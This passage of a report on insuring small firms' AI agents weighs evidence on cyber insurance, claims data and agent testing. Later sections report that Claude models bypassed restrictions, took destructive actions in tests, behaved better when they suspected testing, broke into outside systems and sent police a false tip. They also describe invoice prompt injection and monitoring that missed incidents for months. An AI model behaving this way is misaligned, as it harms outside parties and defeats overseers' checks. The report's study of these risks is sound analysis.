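*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

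where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two claim rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here that is 7.84 × 0.0334 ÷ 0.000036, or about 7,300 firms with the control and 7,300 without. The insurer would expect 102 claims in one group and 146 in the other.

| Yearly claims without the control | With it | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% | 1.4% | 7,300 |
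| 2% | 1.8% | 73,000 |

An insurer needs more customers to measure how well a control works when nearly all of them already have it. If 96% have it, the insurer needs about 110,000 customers to find enough firms without it. By making MFA compulsory, insurers therefore made it much harder to learn from their own claims how well MFA works.

This arithmetic casts doubt on some published results. At the 9.6% event rate in Marsh McLennan's first study, reliably detecting a 9% difference between two kinds of MFA would require about 17,500 firms of each kind. Marsh's announcement gives no margin of error, and its sample of "thousands of organisations" may be too small to detect that difference reliably.

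An insurer could instead follow about 1,500 firms in each group for five years. That might work for a door lock, but the vendor of a bookkeeping agent will probably have replaced the model several times by then, and criminals will have changed their methods. Adding firms or years also doesn't correct for the other differences between firms that have a control and firms that don't.

### What lawyers keep out of writing

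An insurer can learn from a claim only if it knows what went wrong, and for small claims it often doesn't find out. If the bookkeeping firm's agent sends $40,000 to a fraudster, a thorough investigation could cost a large part of that sum. The insurer's file may record only a fraudulent payment and the $35,000 it paid out, not whether the account was new or whether anyone had approved the transfer.

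Larger incidents are investigated, but insurers seldom receive the findings in writing. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains why, drawing on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. Customers who sue a company after a breach can usually demand its documents, but American law exempts communications made to obtain legal advice, a protection called privilege. A similar rule covers material prepared for a lawsuit. After a breach, companies therefore often let a lawyer hire the investigators, hoping that their work will stay confidential.

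Courts have not always accepted claims of privilege. In 2020 a federal court rejected the bank Capital One's claim over an investigator's report, and *Privilege Under Fire*, by the American law firm Baker Donelson, describes a growing trend of similar rulings. Many lawyers responded by avoiding reports that they might have to hand over. About half of the 23 lawyers in the study normally told investigators not to write one, and none always encouraged it. One investigator said that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

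Insurers mostly learn what an investigation found through a phone call from the lawyer. One broker described lawyers showing slides to insurers and refusing to let them take a photograph. An insurer compared the process to a game of telephone, in which the investigator tells the firm, the firm tells the lawyer, and the answers come out jumbled. Insurers accept this partly because they would have to pay if customers sued and won. They also worry that firms would switch insurers if they insisted on more information.

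The few written reports are a biased sample. Several lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the firm had good security than when it had been negligent. An insurer that studied only those reports would see many attacks on careful firms and might conclude that being careful doesn't help.

Small firms probably get the least documentation. Insurers keep lists of approved law firms, and some of these handle thousands of incidents a year at low rates, following a fixed routine and writing little down. One lawyer said that insurers asked for reports on claims in the millions but not on smaller ones. This also hurts the small firm, because an owner who heard the advice only once, on a call, has no written record to consult six months later.

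Schwarcz and colleagues propose extending legal privilege to incident response whether or not a lawyer directs it, and in return requiring firms to disclose specific technical facts. This would remove firms' reason for avoiding written reports without letting them hide what happened. But it wouldn't pay for investigating a $40,000 loss. A one-page form with fixed questions about the payment, the approval and the agent's permissions would be more realistic for a claim of that size.

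### Sharing claims between insurers

Few insurers have 14,600 comparable small customers, so insurers could learn more by combining their records. CyberAcuView, a company that several large cyber insurers set up in 2021, collects and analyses cyber data for the industry. Trout and colleagues want insurers and reinsurers to build something similar for AI incidents. No public study seems to have used CyberAcuView's data to show which controls protect small firms, so it is hard to judge how much its members have learned.

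Many insurers regard their data as an advantage over competitors. *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality under a mandatory cyber data sharing* (Barreto, Reinert and colleagues, 2023) cites focus groups with 12 cyber insurance professionals, who asked why an established insurer would help newcomers by sharing data. One said, "People are insanely protective," and some considered even the application form a secret.

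Governments could make sharing compulsory, but Barreto and colleagues show how this might backfire. In their model, two insurers compete to sell the same cover without knowing what claims will cost. Each has its own estimate and can pay to make it more accurate, for example by investigating claims more carefully. If the law forces them to share, each also sees the other's estimate. In some cases, both insurers would invest in better estimates without sharing, but at most one does when sharing is compulsory.

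Part of the reason is that an insurer gains less from good data when it can use a competitor's. Let the uncertainty about claims costs, measured as a variance, be 100 before anyone collects data. Suppose an estimate has an error variance of 100 if the insurer spends nothing on quality and 25 if it invests. Combining independent estimates means adding the inverses of their variances, which gives these results:

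| What the insurer can see | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Its own poor data | 50 |
| Its own good data | 20 |
| Two sets of poor data | 33 |
| Its own poor data and a competitor's good data | 17 |
| Two sets of good data | 11 |

Without data sharing, investing lowers an insurer's uncertainty from 50 to 20. If the insurer already receives a competitor's good data, investing lowers its uncertainty only from 17 to 11, which may not be worth the money.

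The same numbers also weaken the case against sharing. If the insurers share data and only one keeps investing, both end up with an uncertainty of 17, which is better than the 20 each has when both invest but don't share. In this example, sharing does harm only if both stop investing. Barreto and colleagues also built their model around risks that hit every insurer at once, such as a flaw in software that everybody uses. For an ordinary question, such as whether a second approval prevents fraud at bookkeepers, the extra claims data are probably worth more than the lost investment. Insurers would still need to record the same facts in the same way for the combined data to be useful.

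### Anaesthetists and the Closed Claims Project

American anaesthetists began learning from insurers' records in the mid-1980s, and Trout and colleagues offer this work as a model for AI. In the American Society of Anesthesiologists' Closed Claims Project, doctors read malpractice insurers' files on resolved claims and summarised each file on a standard form. The files contained medical records, expert opinions and the outcome of the case.

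The reviewers found that many of the worst injuries happened because a patient wasn't getting enough oxygen and nobody noticed in time. They judged that better monitoring could have prevented many of these injuries. Two devices were becoming available, a finger clip that measures oxygen in the blood and a monitor that measures carbon dioxide in the breath. The findings supported professional standards that made both routine. According to Trout and colleagues, the project's lessons contributed to a sharp fall in deaths and made insurance easier to get.

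The evidence supports little more than saying that the project helped, and no one can put a reliable percentage on its share of the improvement. Hospitals were also adopting better drugs, equipment and training, and a Harvard group had written monitoring standards before the project had published much. In 2006, the project's own researchers reported that the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage had been falling since the 1970s, and that the fall seemed unrelated to the spread of the two monitors. Claims files don't show how many operations went well, so no one can calculate a death rate from them. A Danish trial that randomly assigned about 20,000 patients to have the finger clip or not found no difference in deaths, but deaths were too rare for even a trial that large to settle whether the clip prevents them.

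The project's method would still suit small firms better than a ranking like Marsh McLennan's. The doctors spotted a recurring problem without needing thousands of patients in each group. If a specialist read 50 claims in which an AI agent had paid a fraudster, and 45 of the payments had gone to new accounts that nobody had confirmed by phone, insurers would know which control to try first. They would not know how many losses it would prevent, but they could test that afterwards.

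The anaesthetists had some advantages that insurers of small firms lack. A professional society ran the project, so no insurer had to give its secrets to a competitor. The lawsuits were finished, which removed most of the reason for secrecy. Hospitals also keep a detailed record of every operation, whereas a bookkeeping firm has a record of its agent's actions only if someone turned on logging.

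## Whether insured firms became more secure

An insurer can use claims records to compare its customers with one another, but not to tell whether buying insurance made them safer, because everyone in the records has bought it. To find that out, researchers need a comparison group of uninsured firms, or records of the same firms from before and after they bought a policy. Few studies have either kind of data. None of those studies covers AI agents, and most cover companies far larger than the bookkeeping firm.

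### Woods and Moore's assessment

People expected cyber insurance to improve security long before anyone tested whether it did. In 2001 the security writer Bruce Schneier imagined every organisation buying it and earning discounts for replacing insecure software. In *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore (2020) listed five ways insurers were said to improve security. They looked for evidence of each in earlier studies and in interviews with nine underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market.

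| What insurers were supposed to do | What Woods and Moore found |
|---|---|
| Assess customers' security | They did, but many forms skipped whole areas, and some questions went unanswered |
| Reward security with discounts | Most controls cost far more than they saved in premiums |
| Write security duties into the policy | Almost none did. Policies excluded kinds of loss, not careless behaviour |
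| Help after an incident | All nine underwriters thought this reduced losses |
| Learn from claims and research | Individual underwriters studied hard, but policies and methods barely changed |

They concluded that cyber insurance was "not fully delivering on its predicted governance functions". In their view, a discount for controls that a firm already has doesn't encourage anyone to add them. Insurers also seemed slow to react to attacks. In a 2017 survey of 395 insurance professionals, 45% said large attacks such as the WannaCry ransomware outbreak had not affected underwriting at all.

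Part of this verdict is now out of date, because insurers soon afterwards began refusing firms that lacked MFA or offline backups, a much stronger measure than any Woods and Moore had found. Their praise for help after an incident has held up better, though they noted a conflict of interest. A public apology might persuade a regulator to reduce a fine that the insurer would pay, but it might also drive away customers, a loss the insurer wouldn't cover. All this evidence concerns what insurers did, so it cannot show whether their customers had fewer incidents than other firms.

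### What firms did to get insurance

Several surveys since then have asked firms what they did to get covered. Pain and Romanosky cite one by Delinea, in which about 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. In another, by Sophos, 76% had spent more on security so they could apply. Delinea and Sophos both sell security products, so they benefit if firms believe that insurers expect such purchases.

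The surveys also don't compare applicants with firms that didn't apply. Almost any firm could have reported a recent purchase in those years. In Hajizada and colleagues' study of ransomware victims, the average number of security products rose from 2.5 in 2018 to 5.1 in 2022 even among organisations that reported no attack.

An attack can also lead a firm to buy both insurance and security. Dingchen Ning found that the broker's clients were more likely to seek insurance after an incident, and the ransomware victims added more kinds of security product than similar organisations did. A study that followed only new insurance customers might therefore find that their security improved even if their insurers had asked for nothing.

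In a comparison by the broker Howden, 35% of insured firms said that services before and after an incident improved their ability to respond to an attack, compared with 15% of uninsured firms, according to Pain and Romanosky. These figures measure the firms' opinions of the services, and a firm may think well of a service because it paid for it. Howden also estimated how much European companies could save through insurance and security controls combined, according to Insurance Journal's *Cyberattacks Cost Continental Europe’s Largest Economies €307B Over 5 Years* (2025). Because the estimate doesn't separate the two, it can't show what insurance adds to the controls.

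### Following firms after they buy

The most relevant study is *MythBusters* (2026), from the University of St. Gallen and Marsh, which earns money by arranging insurance. It examines whether criminals target insured firms because they expect an insurer to pay the ransom. The same method could also show whether insurance makes attacks less likely.

The researchers used more than ten years of records on Marsh clients with revenue below $1 billion, some of which bought cyber insurance during the period and some of which never did. They grouped clients whose risk had changed in similar ways before any of them bought insurance, lined up the buyers by year of purchase, and compared them with the non-buyers in the years that followed. They also adjusted for revenue, number of employees, industry, location and calendar year. This reduces the risk of crediting insurance for the good security of firms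 that were already careful.

Marsh found no statistically significant change in ransomware attacks after firms bought insurance. Its title states that buying insurance "Doesn't Change Your Risk of an Attack", which goes further than the evidence. Insurance may have no effect, or the study may have included too few attacks to detect one.

Marsh doesn't publish enough to tell which. It doesn't give the number of clients, and it shows its 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of effects that fit the data) only on a chart whose scale runs from −5% to 15%. If these are percentage points, some of the intervals are probably several points wide, while halving a 1% yearly risk would lower an estimate by half a point, a fortieth of the chart's height.

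Even a fairly large study could miss an important effect. Suppose 2,000 firms buy insurance, 2,000 similar firms don't, and 1% of each group suffers a ransomware attack in a year. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to +0.6 percentage points. The researchers would report no significant difference, but the data would also be consistent with insurance cutting or raising the risk by more than half.

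Other features of the study could hide a benefit. Insured clients have more reason to report attacks to Marsh, which could hide a real fall in attacks. The study assumes that clients used only one broker. If some "uninsured" clients had bought a policy elsewhere, the difference between insured and uninsured firms would look smaller than it was. The study also combines results for firms that bought insurance before insurers required MFA and firms that bought it afterwards, and the two groups' experience may have been quite different.

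Marsh has a commercial interest in this result because it doesn't want clients to be afraid of buying insurance. But a finding that insurance reduced attacks would have helped sales even more, and Marsh doesn't claim to have found this.

Pain and Romanosky report that Ning reached a similar result. Buying insurance did not seem to increase a firm's risk, whether he measured it by incidents or by an outside company's security score. The scores are useful because they can change without an attack. However, Ning works at St. Gallen and used data from "one of the largest insurance brokers", so the two studies may share some records and shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

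### Whether insurance replaces security

*Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023), a working paper, appears to find the moral hazard that these two studies did not. It covers companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large and medium-sized listed American companies, and uses their security scores from October 2022 to October 2023. The scores come from SecurityScorecard, which rates companies from A to F on what it can observe from outside, such as how quickly they install updates. Companies with cyber insurance tended to be riskier and to suffer more attacks. Oyima-Antseleve concludes that they were buying insurance instead of improving their defences.

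Adverse selection could produce the same pattern. If companies buy insurance after their score falls, as Ning found, insured companies will have worse scores even if none of them became careless. Oyima-Antseleve mentions both explanations, but a year of scores gives little opportunity to compare companies before and well after they bought insurance.

The result would be hard to apply to a small firm even if moral hazard explained all of it. Oyima-Antseleve gives the example of the retailer Target, whose data breach initially cost $252 million. After $90 million from insurers and $57 million in tax deductions, Target had lost about 0.1% of a year's sales. A company in that position may reasonably decide that paying for a breach is cheaper than preventing one. A bookkeeper with $1 million in annual sales who loses $100,000 has lost 10% of a year's sales, so she has much more reason to prevent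 the loss, provided she knows it could happen.

### More effort after a breach

Insurance might make a firm less careful before a breach but better at limiting the damage afterward. Hui, Hui and Yue (2019) modeled this mathematically in *Cyber Insurance and Risk Management*, and the later version, *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, sets out the model in two stages. The firm first decides how much to spend on prevention. If a breach happens, the firm learns how bad it is and decides how much to spend on specialists who can limit the loss.

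Let *r* be what the firm spends on specialists and *M*(*r*) the loss that remains. An uninsured firm pays *r* + *M*(*r*), so it keeps spending until another dollar saves only a dollar. An insurer might pay a share *δ* of the specialists' fees and of those losses that the policy covers, which are a share *β* of the total. The insured firm then pays

(1 − *δ*)*r* + (1 − *δβ*)*M*(*r*),

and it keeps spending until another dollar saves only (1 − *δ*)/(1 − *δβ*) dollars.

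Suppose the bookkeeper's policy pays 80% of specialists' fees but covers only half of her losses, and pays 80% of that half. She then bears 20 cents of each dollar of fees and 60 cents of each dollar of losses, so she will keep buying help until another dollar of it prevents only 33 cents of losses. If the policy paid 80% of all her losses, she would stop when another dollar of help prevented a dollar of losses, as she would without insurance. She buys the extra help only because the insurer pays a larger share of the fees than of the losses.

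Extra effort that costs a dollar and saves 33 cents is wasteful unless it also protects somebody else. At the bookkeeping firm, it might protect clients, who may suffer from a leak of their tax details in ways the firm would never pay for.

The model predicts that insured firms will usually spend less on prevention, because a breach will cost them less. But it assumes an insurer that ignores a firm's prevention when setting the price and imposes no conditions. The prediction therefore fits an insurer that sells a cheap policy without asking questions better than one that refuses applicants without MFA. Hui and colleagues had no data on real firms, so the model can't show how large either effect is.

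It does suggest that researchers should measure the cost of incidents as well as their number. If an insurer's specialist persuades a bank to freeze a fraudulent payment an hour after an AI agent sends it, the firm has still had an incident, so a study like Marsh's would record no improvement. Marsh says future studies will look at the severity of attacks.

### The German figures

Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) gives a much more favourable comparison. The company, which insures businesses, reports that in Germany losses at firms with cyber insurance rose by about 70% over four years, while the economic impact of cybercrime rose by 250%. It attributes the difference to policyholders' awareness and to insurers' conditions, advice and help. Its press release, *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain*, describes "a resilience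 gap of more than 3:1".

The two percentages don't come from one survey of insured and uninsured firms. Allianz Commercial takes the 70% from unnamed "insurance industry figures" and doesn't say whether it is a total or an average per firm. For the 250% it cites Bitkom (2024), a German digital industry association that asked 1,003 companies about losses from theft, industrial espionage and sabotage. These include stolen equipment and other crimes that involve no hacking. Bitkom also publishes narrower figures for cyberattacks alone:

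| Year | All losses in Bitkom's surveys | Losses from cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | about €103 billion a year | |
| 2021 | €223.5 billion | €132 billion |
| 2022 | | €128 billion |
| 2023 | €205.9 billion | €148 billion |
| 2024 | €266.6 billion | €179 billion |

The total for 2018/19 comes from Lüthje's *220 billion euros in damage from cyber attacks per year*, and the later totals come from Bitkom. The cyberattack figures also come from Bitkom, and Bain's *mission cybersecurity 2024* (2024) reproduces those for 2021 to 2023.

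None of these series rose by 250%. The total grew by 159% between 2018/19 and 2024, and by 19% between 2021 and 2024. €266.6 billion is about 260% of €103 billion, so someone may have mistaken a rise *to* roughly 250% of the old figure for a rise *of* 250%. Losses from cyberattacks grew by 36% from 2021 to 2024. GTAI's *German Cybersecurity Continues Double-Digit Growth* cites a later Bitkom estimate of over €202.5 billion, which is 53% above the 2021 figure. If the 70% covers about the same period, insured firms' losses rose faster than everyone else's.

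Comparing insured with uninsured firms wouldn't show that insurance is harmful, because the groups are too different. Large firms are more likely to be insured. ZEW's *Companies Insure Against Cyberattacks* reports that in Germany's information economy, 46% of small firms have cyber insurance, compared with about two-thirds of firms with at least 100 employees. BaFin's *Cyber insurance* (2024), a survey of insurers by the German financial regulator, found that large companies paid over 80% of the premiums. Allianz Commercial's head of cyber for North America also says that companies that buy cover "tend to be risk aware" and are more willing to invest in security, which would make them differ from uninsured firms even if insurance had no effect.

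The "3:1" ratio is also wrong. If insured losses had risen from 100 to 170 and all losses from 100 to 350, all losses would now be about twice insured losses.

British figures suggest the opposite. Insurance Journal reports that insurers paid UK businesses £197 million in cyber claims in 2024, 230% more than in 2023, although firms had taken out only 17% more policies. By Allianz Commercial's reasoning, insured British firms had become far less resilient within a year, but a few large claims could account for much of the rise. National totals are also a poor guide to small firms. *German SMEs face lower cyber losses, but risks stay high* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey by the insurer HDI of about 1,100 decision-makers at small and medium-sized German firms, along with some self-employed people. The survey found that the average loss from a successful attack had fallen.

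### Gaps between insurers' loss ratios

If insurers can make customers safer, the insurers that try hardest should pay less in claims. Trout and colleagues cite a 29% gap between the best-performing quarter of large cyber insurers and the market, but luck alone could produce a gap of that size.

If 20 insurers had identical customers, prices and advice, their results would still differ by luck. If each expected 300 claims a year, and the standard deviation of claim sizes were four times the mean because a few claims are enormous, an insurer's total claims would typically vary by √((1 + 4²)/300), or 24%, from year to year. The total claims of the five luckiest insurers would be about 1.2 times that, or 29%, below the average. Ranking the insurers on five years of results would shrink this gap to about 13%, so a difference that lasts for years is better evidence of skill.

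Price differences can widen the gap further. A Marsh broker told S&P Global that British cyber prices had fallen by 7% on average, but by 19% for companies with revenue between £1 billion and £5 billion. Even if claims and customers' security stayed the same, an insurer's loss ratio of 50% would rise to 54% after the average price cut and to 62% after the larger one.

In Germany, the financial regulator BaFin found that the loss ratios of the ten largest cyber insurers ranged from 20.1% to 112.8% in 2022. Differences in customers' security are unlikely to explain all of this more than fivefold gap.

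A fairer test would rank insurers on one year's claims and then compare them on the next year's, because some insurers rank well in a single year by luck. It would count claims per policy among firms of similar size and industry, so that differences in price don't affect the comparison. The result would still be affected by how carefully insurers select their customers. To reduce that problem, researchers could follow firms that had to change insurer because theirs left the market, and see whether claims fell among those that moved to an insurer that gives more help.

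### What is known about small firms

| Source | Design | Firms | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woods and Moore | Interviews and review of studies | Clients of all sizes | Little influence on security, except after incidents | No data on firms' incidents, and older than the strict conditions |
| Delinea and Sophos | Surveys of insurance buyers | Varies by survey | Most spent more on security before getting cover | No uninsured firms, and both sell security |
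| Marsh | Buyers before and after purchase, compared with non-buyers | Revenue under $1 billion | No detectable change in ransomware attacks | Could miss a substantial benefit or harm |
| Ning | Broker's American clients, 2019 to 2022 | Small and large | Riskier firms sought cover, with no sign of more risk afterwards | May share Marsh's data |
| Oyima-Antseleve | Security scores of insured and uninsured companies | S&P 1500 companies | Insured companies were riskier | Adverse selection could explain it |
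| Hui and colleagues | Mathematical model | None | Less prevention, more effort after a breach | No conditions or discounts |
| Allianz Commercial | Comparison of two national trends | Mostly large insured companies, and the whole economy | Insured losses rose more slowly | Different measures, and the 250% doesn't match its source |
| Trout and colleagues | Ranking of insurers by loss ratio | Large insurers' customers | The best quarter was 29% below the market | Luck, prices and choice of customers |

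None of these studies shows separately whether firms with fewer than 50 employees became safer or more careless after buying insurance. Companies within Marsh's $1 billion limit could range from a ten-person firm to one with a security department and a thousand times the revenue.

Ning found that smaller firms with a recent incident received higher coverage limits, but that smaller firms' security scores made no meaningful difference to their premiums. A small firm therefore had little prospect of paying less by improving its score. This agrees with the flat prices that insurers filed with American regulators. It suggests that if insurance did improve small firms' security, it did so through conditions, advice or help after an incident.

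Researchers studying firms that use AI agents could learn more quickly by checking controls than by waiting for losses. Suppose 40% of uninsured bookkeepers require a second person to approve payments to new accounts, and insurance would raise that to 50%. A trial that offered free cover to a random half of the firms would have an 80% chance of detecting this change with about 390 firms in each half, if nearly all of those offered cover accepted it. Detecting a fall in losses would take thousands of firms in each half. A test payment at the end of the year would show whether a firm actually required the second approval.

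## Measuring the risk of one firm's AI agent

An underwriter who receives the bookkeeping firm's application has to assess the risk of one agent and can't wait for a study of thousands of firms. The expected loss depends on how often the agent makes a costly mistake, how many of those mistakes someone catches in time, and how much the rest can cost.

The underwriter can work out the largest payment loss without testing the agent. Suppose the bank lets the agent pay out at most $20,000 a day, and the office manager compares the bank statement with the approved invoices every five working days. The agent could then pay out about $100,000 before anyone checks. Checking twice as often would halve that. Losses from wrong tax returns have no such limit, because they depend on what the clients owe and how long the error lasts.

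The firm can also measure how well its staff catch mistakes. The owner could slip ten wrong invoices into the month's approvals and count how many her staff reject. If they reject eight, the true share they catch is probably between 44% and 97%. That range is wide, but it is much more informative than a "yes" on a form. It is much harder to find out how often the agent itself goes wrong.

### Three kinds of test

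Trout and colleagues describe several ways to test an agent, including benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks given to many models so that their scores can be compared. They consider benchmarks useful for a first sort and for spotting trends, but poor for pricing a particular firm's risk. For example, a model that does well on accounting questions may still misread the layout of one supplier's invoices.

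A performance evaluation tests the agent on work like the firm's own. A tester might give the bookkeeping agent 500 old invoices, with the names changed, and compare its actions with the correct ones the firm took at the time.

In red teaming, testers try to make the agent misbehave, for example by hiding instructions in an invoice. This shows whether an attack is possible and how much damage an attacker could do. Trout and colleagues recommend testing with long exchanges, because a model that refuses a request at first may comply by the tenth attempt.

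The costs below are rough estimates that assume each run costs 10 cents in usage fees and a specialist charges $150 an hour.

| Test | What it involves | Cost for one firm |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Looking up published scores for the model | Almost nothing |
| Performance evaluation | 500 runs, and 16 hours to prepare the tasks and correct answers | $2,450 |
| Red teaming | 500 runs, and 40 hours to devise attacks | $6,050 |

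The two tests of this agent that are most informative to an underwriter would cost $8,500, nearly three times the firm's $3,000 premium. Trout and colleagues also suggest chaos testing, in which testers corrupt one agent's output to see whether the other agents stop the error from spreading, but this is little use to a firm with a single agent.

Red teaming alone doesn't give an underwriter the yearly risk. If instructions hidden in an invoice work in 2 of 100 attempts, the underwriter has to guess how many such invoices the firm will receive. With five a year, there is about a 10% chance that at least one works. If a fraudster sent 100, the chance would be about 87%. Attackers also change their method when it fails, so a test with a fixed set of attacks may understate the risk.

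### What a run of clean tests can prove

Suppose the agent completes all 500 invoices correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

For 500 runs, that is 0.6%. If the agent does 10,000 tasks a year, including its 7,200 payments, up to 60 failures a year would be consistent with no failures in the test.

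| Clean runs | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true number may be far lower than 60, or even zero, but the underwriter can't tell from this test. To rule out more than one failure a year, the underwriter would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. One failure in those runs would raise the upper limit to 1.6 a year.

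Some of the behaviour that matters most is rare. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. A test of 500 runs has only about a 5% chance of revealing behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

Most failures, such as filing a bill under the wrong heading, cost little. The insurer's price depends on the few that lead to a claim. The earlier pricing example assumed one such loss in 360,000 payments. Ruling out a higher rate would take 1.08 million runs without such a loss, as many payments as the firm makes in 150 years.

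The calculation also assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the real ones. Testing the agent 500 times on one invoice shows only that it can handle that invoice. If the agent pays twice whenever a supplier sends a corrected bill, and the sample contains no corrected bills, repeating the tests won't reveal the fault.

### Changes between renewals

A test result, like an answer on an application form, can go out of date as soon as the model changes. Trout and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI made more agreeable in 2025. OpenAI reversed the change a week later, after many users found that the model flattered them and reinforced their delusions. A bookkeeping agent with the same fault might too readily accept a supplier's story about a new bank account. A provider can also withdraw a model abruptly, leaving firms with a substitute that nobody has tested on their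 work.

Model changes keep the bookkeeping firm from building a useful record of its own. If the vendor changes the model every three months, the agent does about 2,500 tasks on each version. Even if all of them go well, the record can't rule out 12 failures a year, and the count starts again with the next version.

The vendor is in a much better position to measure the risk. If 1,000 similar firms use its product, they complete about 40,000 tasks on a new version in one working day, more than the 30,000 in the table. Those tasks count as evidence only if the firms would notice a failure.

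Repeating a small test after each change is worth the money even though it can't detect rare faults. Rerunning the same 500 invoices costs $50 once the tasks have been written. If an update raised the failure rate to 2%, the test would show about ten failures, and the vendor could go back to the old version. The test won't catch changes the office manager makes, such as letting the agent add new payees, but the insurer can find those by checking the settings.

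### Tests that don't resemble use

Test conditions can make an agent look much worse than it would be in an office. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. But the testers had deliberately given it internet access, and it ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its general releases. An underwriter would therefore be wrong to apply that rate to a bookkeeping product.

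*Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions 18% to 25% of the time in a coding test in which the testers supplied the start of the model's work. That is thousands of times the rate at which Anthropic's monitoring caught the model getting around restrictions. The two rates aren't directly comparable because they measure different kinds of misconduct, but an underwriter who saw only the first would form a very different view of the model from one who saw only the second.

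Tests can also make an agent look safer than it is, because some models recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic left the full results of one set of tests out of its safety report on Claude Haiku 4.5, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes. The model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative. Claude Opus 4.6 generally behaved better when it suspected a test, according to Upstox, an Indian stockbroker with a news service. Anthropic replied that it could still find the important problems through improved tests, study of the model's internal workings and trials in real use. Those resources may be enough for Anthropic, but an insurer of small firms has none of them.

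Bookkeeping is probably easier to imitate than the situations that made those tests recognizable. The Haiku scenarios included an attempted murder, while a test for the bookkeeping agent could use copies of ordinary invoices. The firm could also avoid the problem by testing the agent on real work. For the first month, the agent would only propose payments, and staff would make them as before and note where they disagreed with the agent. That would provide 600 real tasks for almost no money. If the agent gets all of them right, its failure rate on payments is probably below 0.5%.

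### Losses that nobody notices

When an agent fails, it often keeps running and produces plausible but wrong output, as Trout and colleagues point out. The firm can't claim for a loss it hasn't noticed, and the insurer can't learn from it.

Even a company that builds AI models and employs safety researchers can take months to discover what its agents have done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effect.

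In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a message through a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the message as spam, and the police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them nearly 12 weeks later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or buy anything, but had not told it not to submit forms. The bookkeeping firm's instructions to its agent are likely to have similar gaps.

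A more serious case took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three of the break-ins. That search missed a group of records, and the company did not discover the fourth break-in, which happened in January, until August. It then searched 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found nothing else as serious.

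Fortune (2026) reports that the organisations affected by the first three incidents had also all failed to notice them before Anthropic made contact. One was a security company whose malware scanner had installed Claude's software package, which let Claude obtain and use the company's credentials.

All four break-ins happened in tests without the usual safeguards, so insurers can't use them to estimate how often a bookkeeping agent will misbehave. But they show that keeping a log isn't enough, because Anthropic had records of everything and still took months to find the relevant ones.

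A ten-person firm has far fewer records to check. Suppose six of the agent's 600 monthly payments (1%) are wrong. If an employee spends an hour each month carefully reading a random 60, at a minute each, there is a 47% chance of finding at least one wrong payment in a given month and an 85% chance over three months. These checks would reveal a persistent fault but would probably miss a one-off fraudulent payment.

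Small errors may stay out of the insurer's records even when the firm finds them, because a loss such as a $900 overpayment is far below the deductible. Other errors are discovered too late to help the insurer measure the risk of the agent the firm now uses. A tax authority might question a return two years after the agent prepared it, when the vendor has replaced the model several times.

### Dividing the blame

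After a loss, the insurer also has to work out who or what caused it. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the likely dispute, in which the firm blames the agent's developer, and the developer answers that the firm configured the agent badly or gave it too much access. The developer may also blame the model.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model, because one fault could affect thousands of customers at once. If the bookkeeper's agent invents an invoice number and pays the wrong supplier, the insurer could use this exclusion to refuse the claim if the model caused the error, but not if the vendor's software or the firm's settings caused it.

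To tell whether the model or the vendor's software caused an error, an adjuster could give the same invoice to the model many times without the vendor's software. Suppose the model alone makes the error in 3 runs out of 100, and the vendor's product makes it in 30 out of 100. The vendor's software then seems responsible for most such errors. But about one in ten would have happened anyway, so the adjuster still can't be certain what caused this one.

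The adjuster can do this only if the firm or vendor kept the invoice, the agent's instructions and a record of what it did, and if the provider still offers that version of the model. Even these records may not be enough, because the agent may have followed instructions on a web page that has since changed. Trout and colleagues admit that the exclusion is practically unenforceable without good logs, and that few claims will be large enough to justify the full investigation. A $40,000 claim at a bookkeeping firm probably would not justify it.

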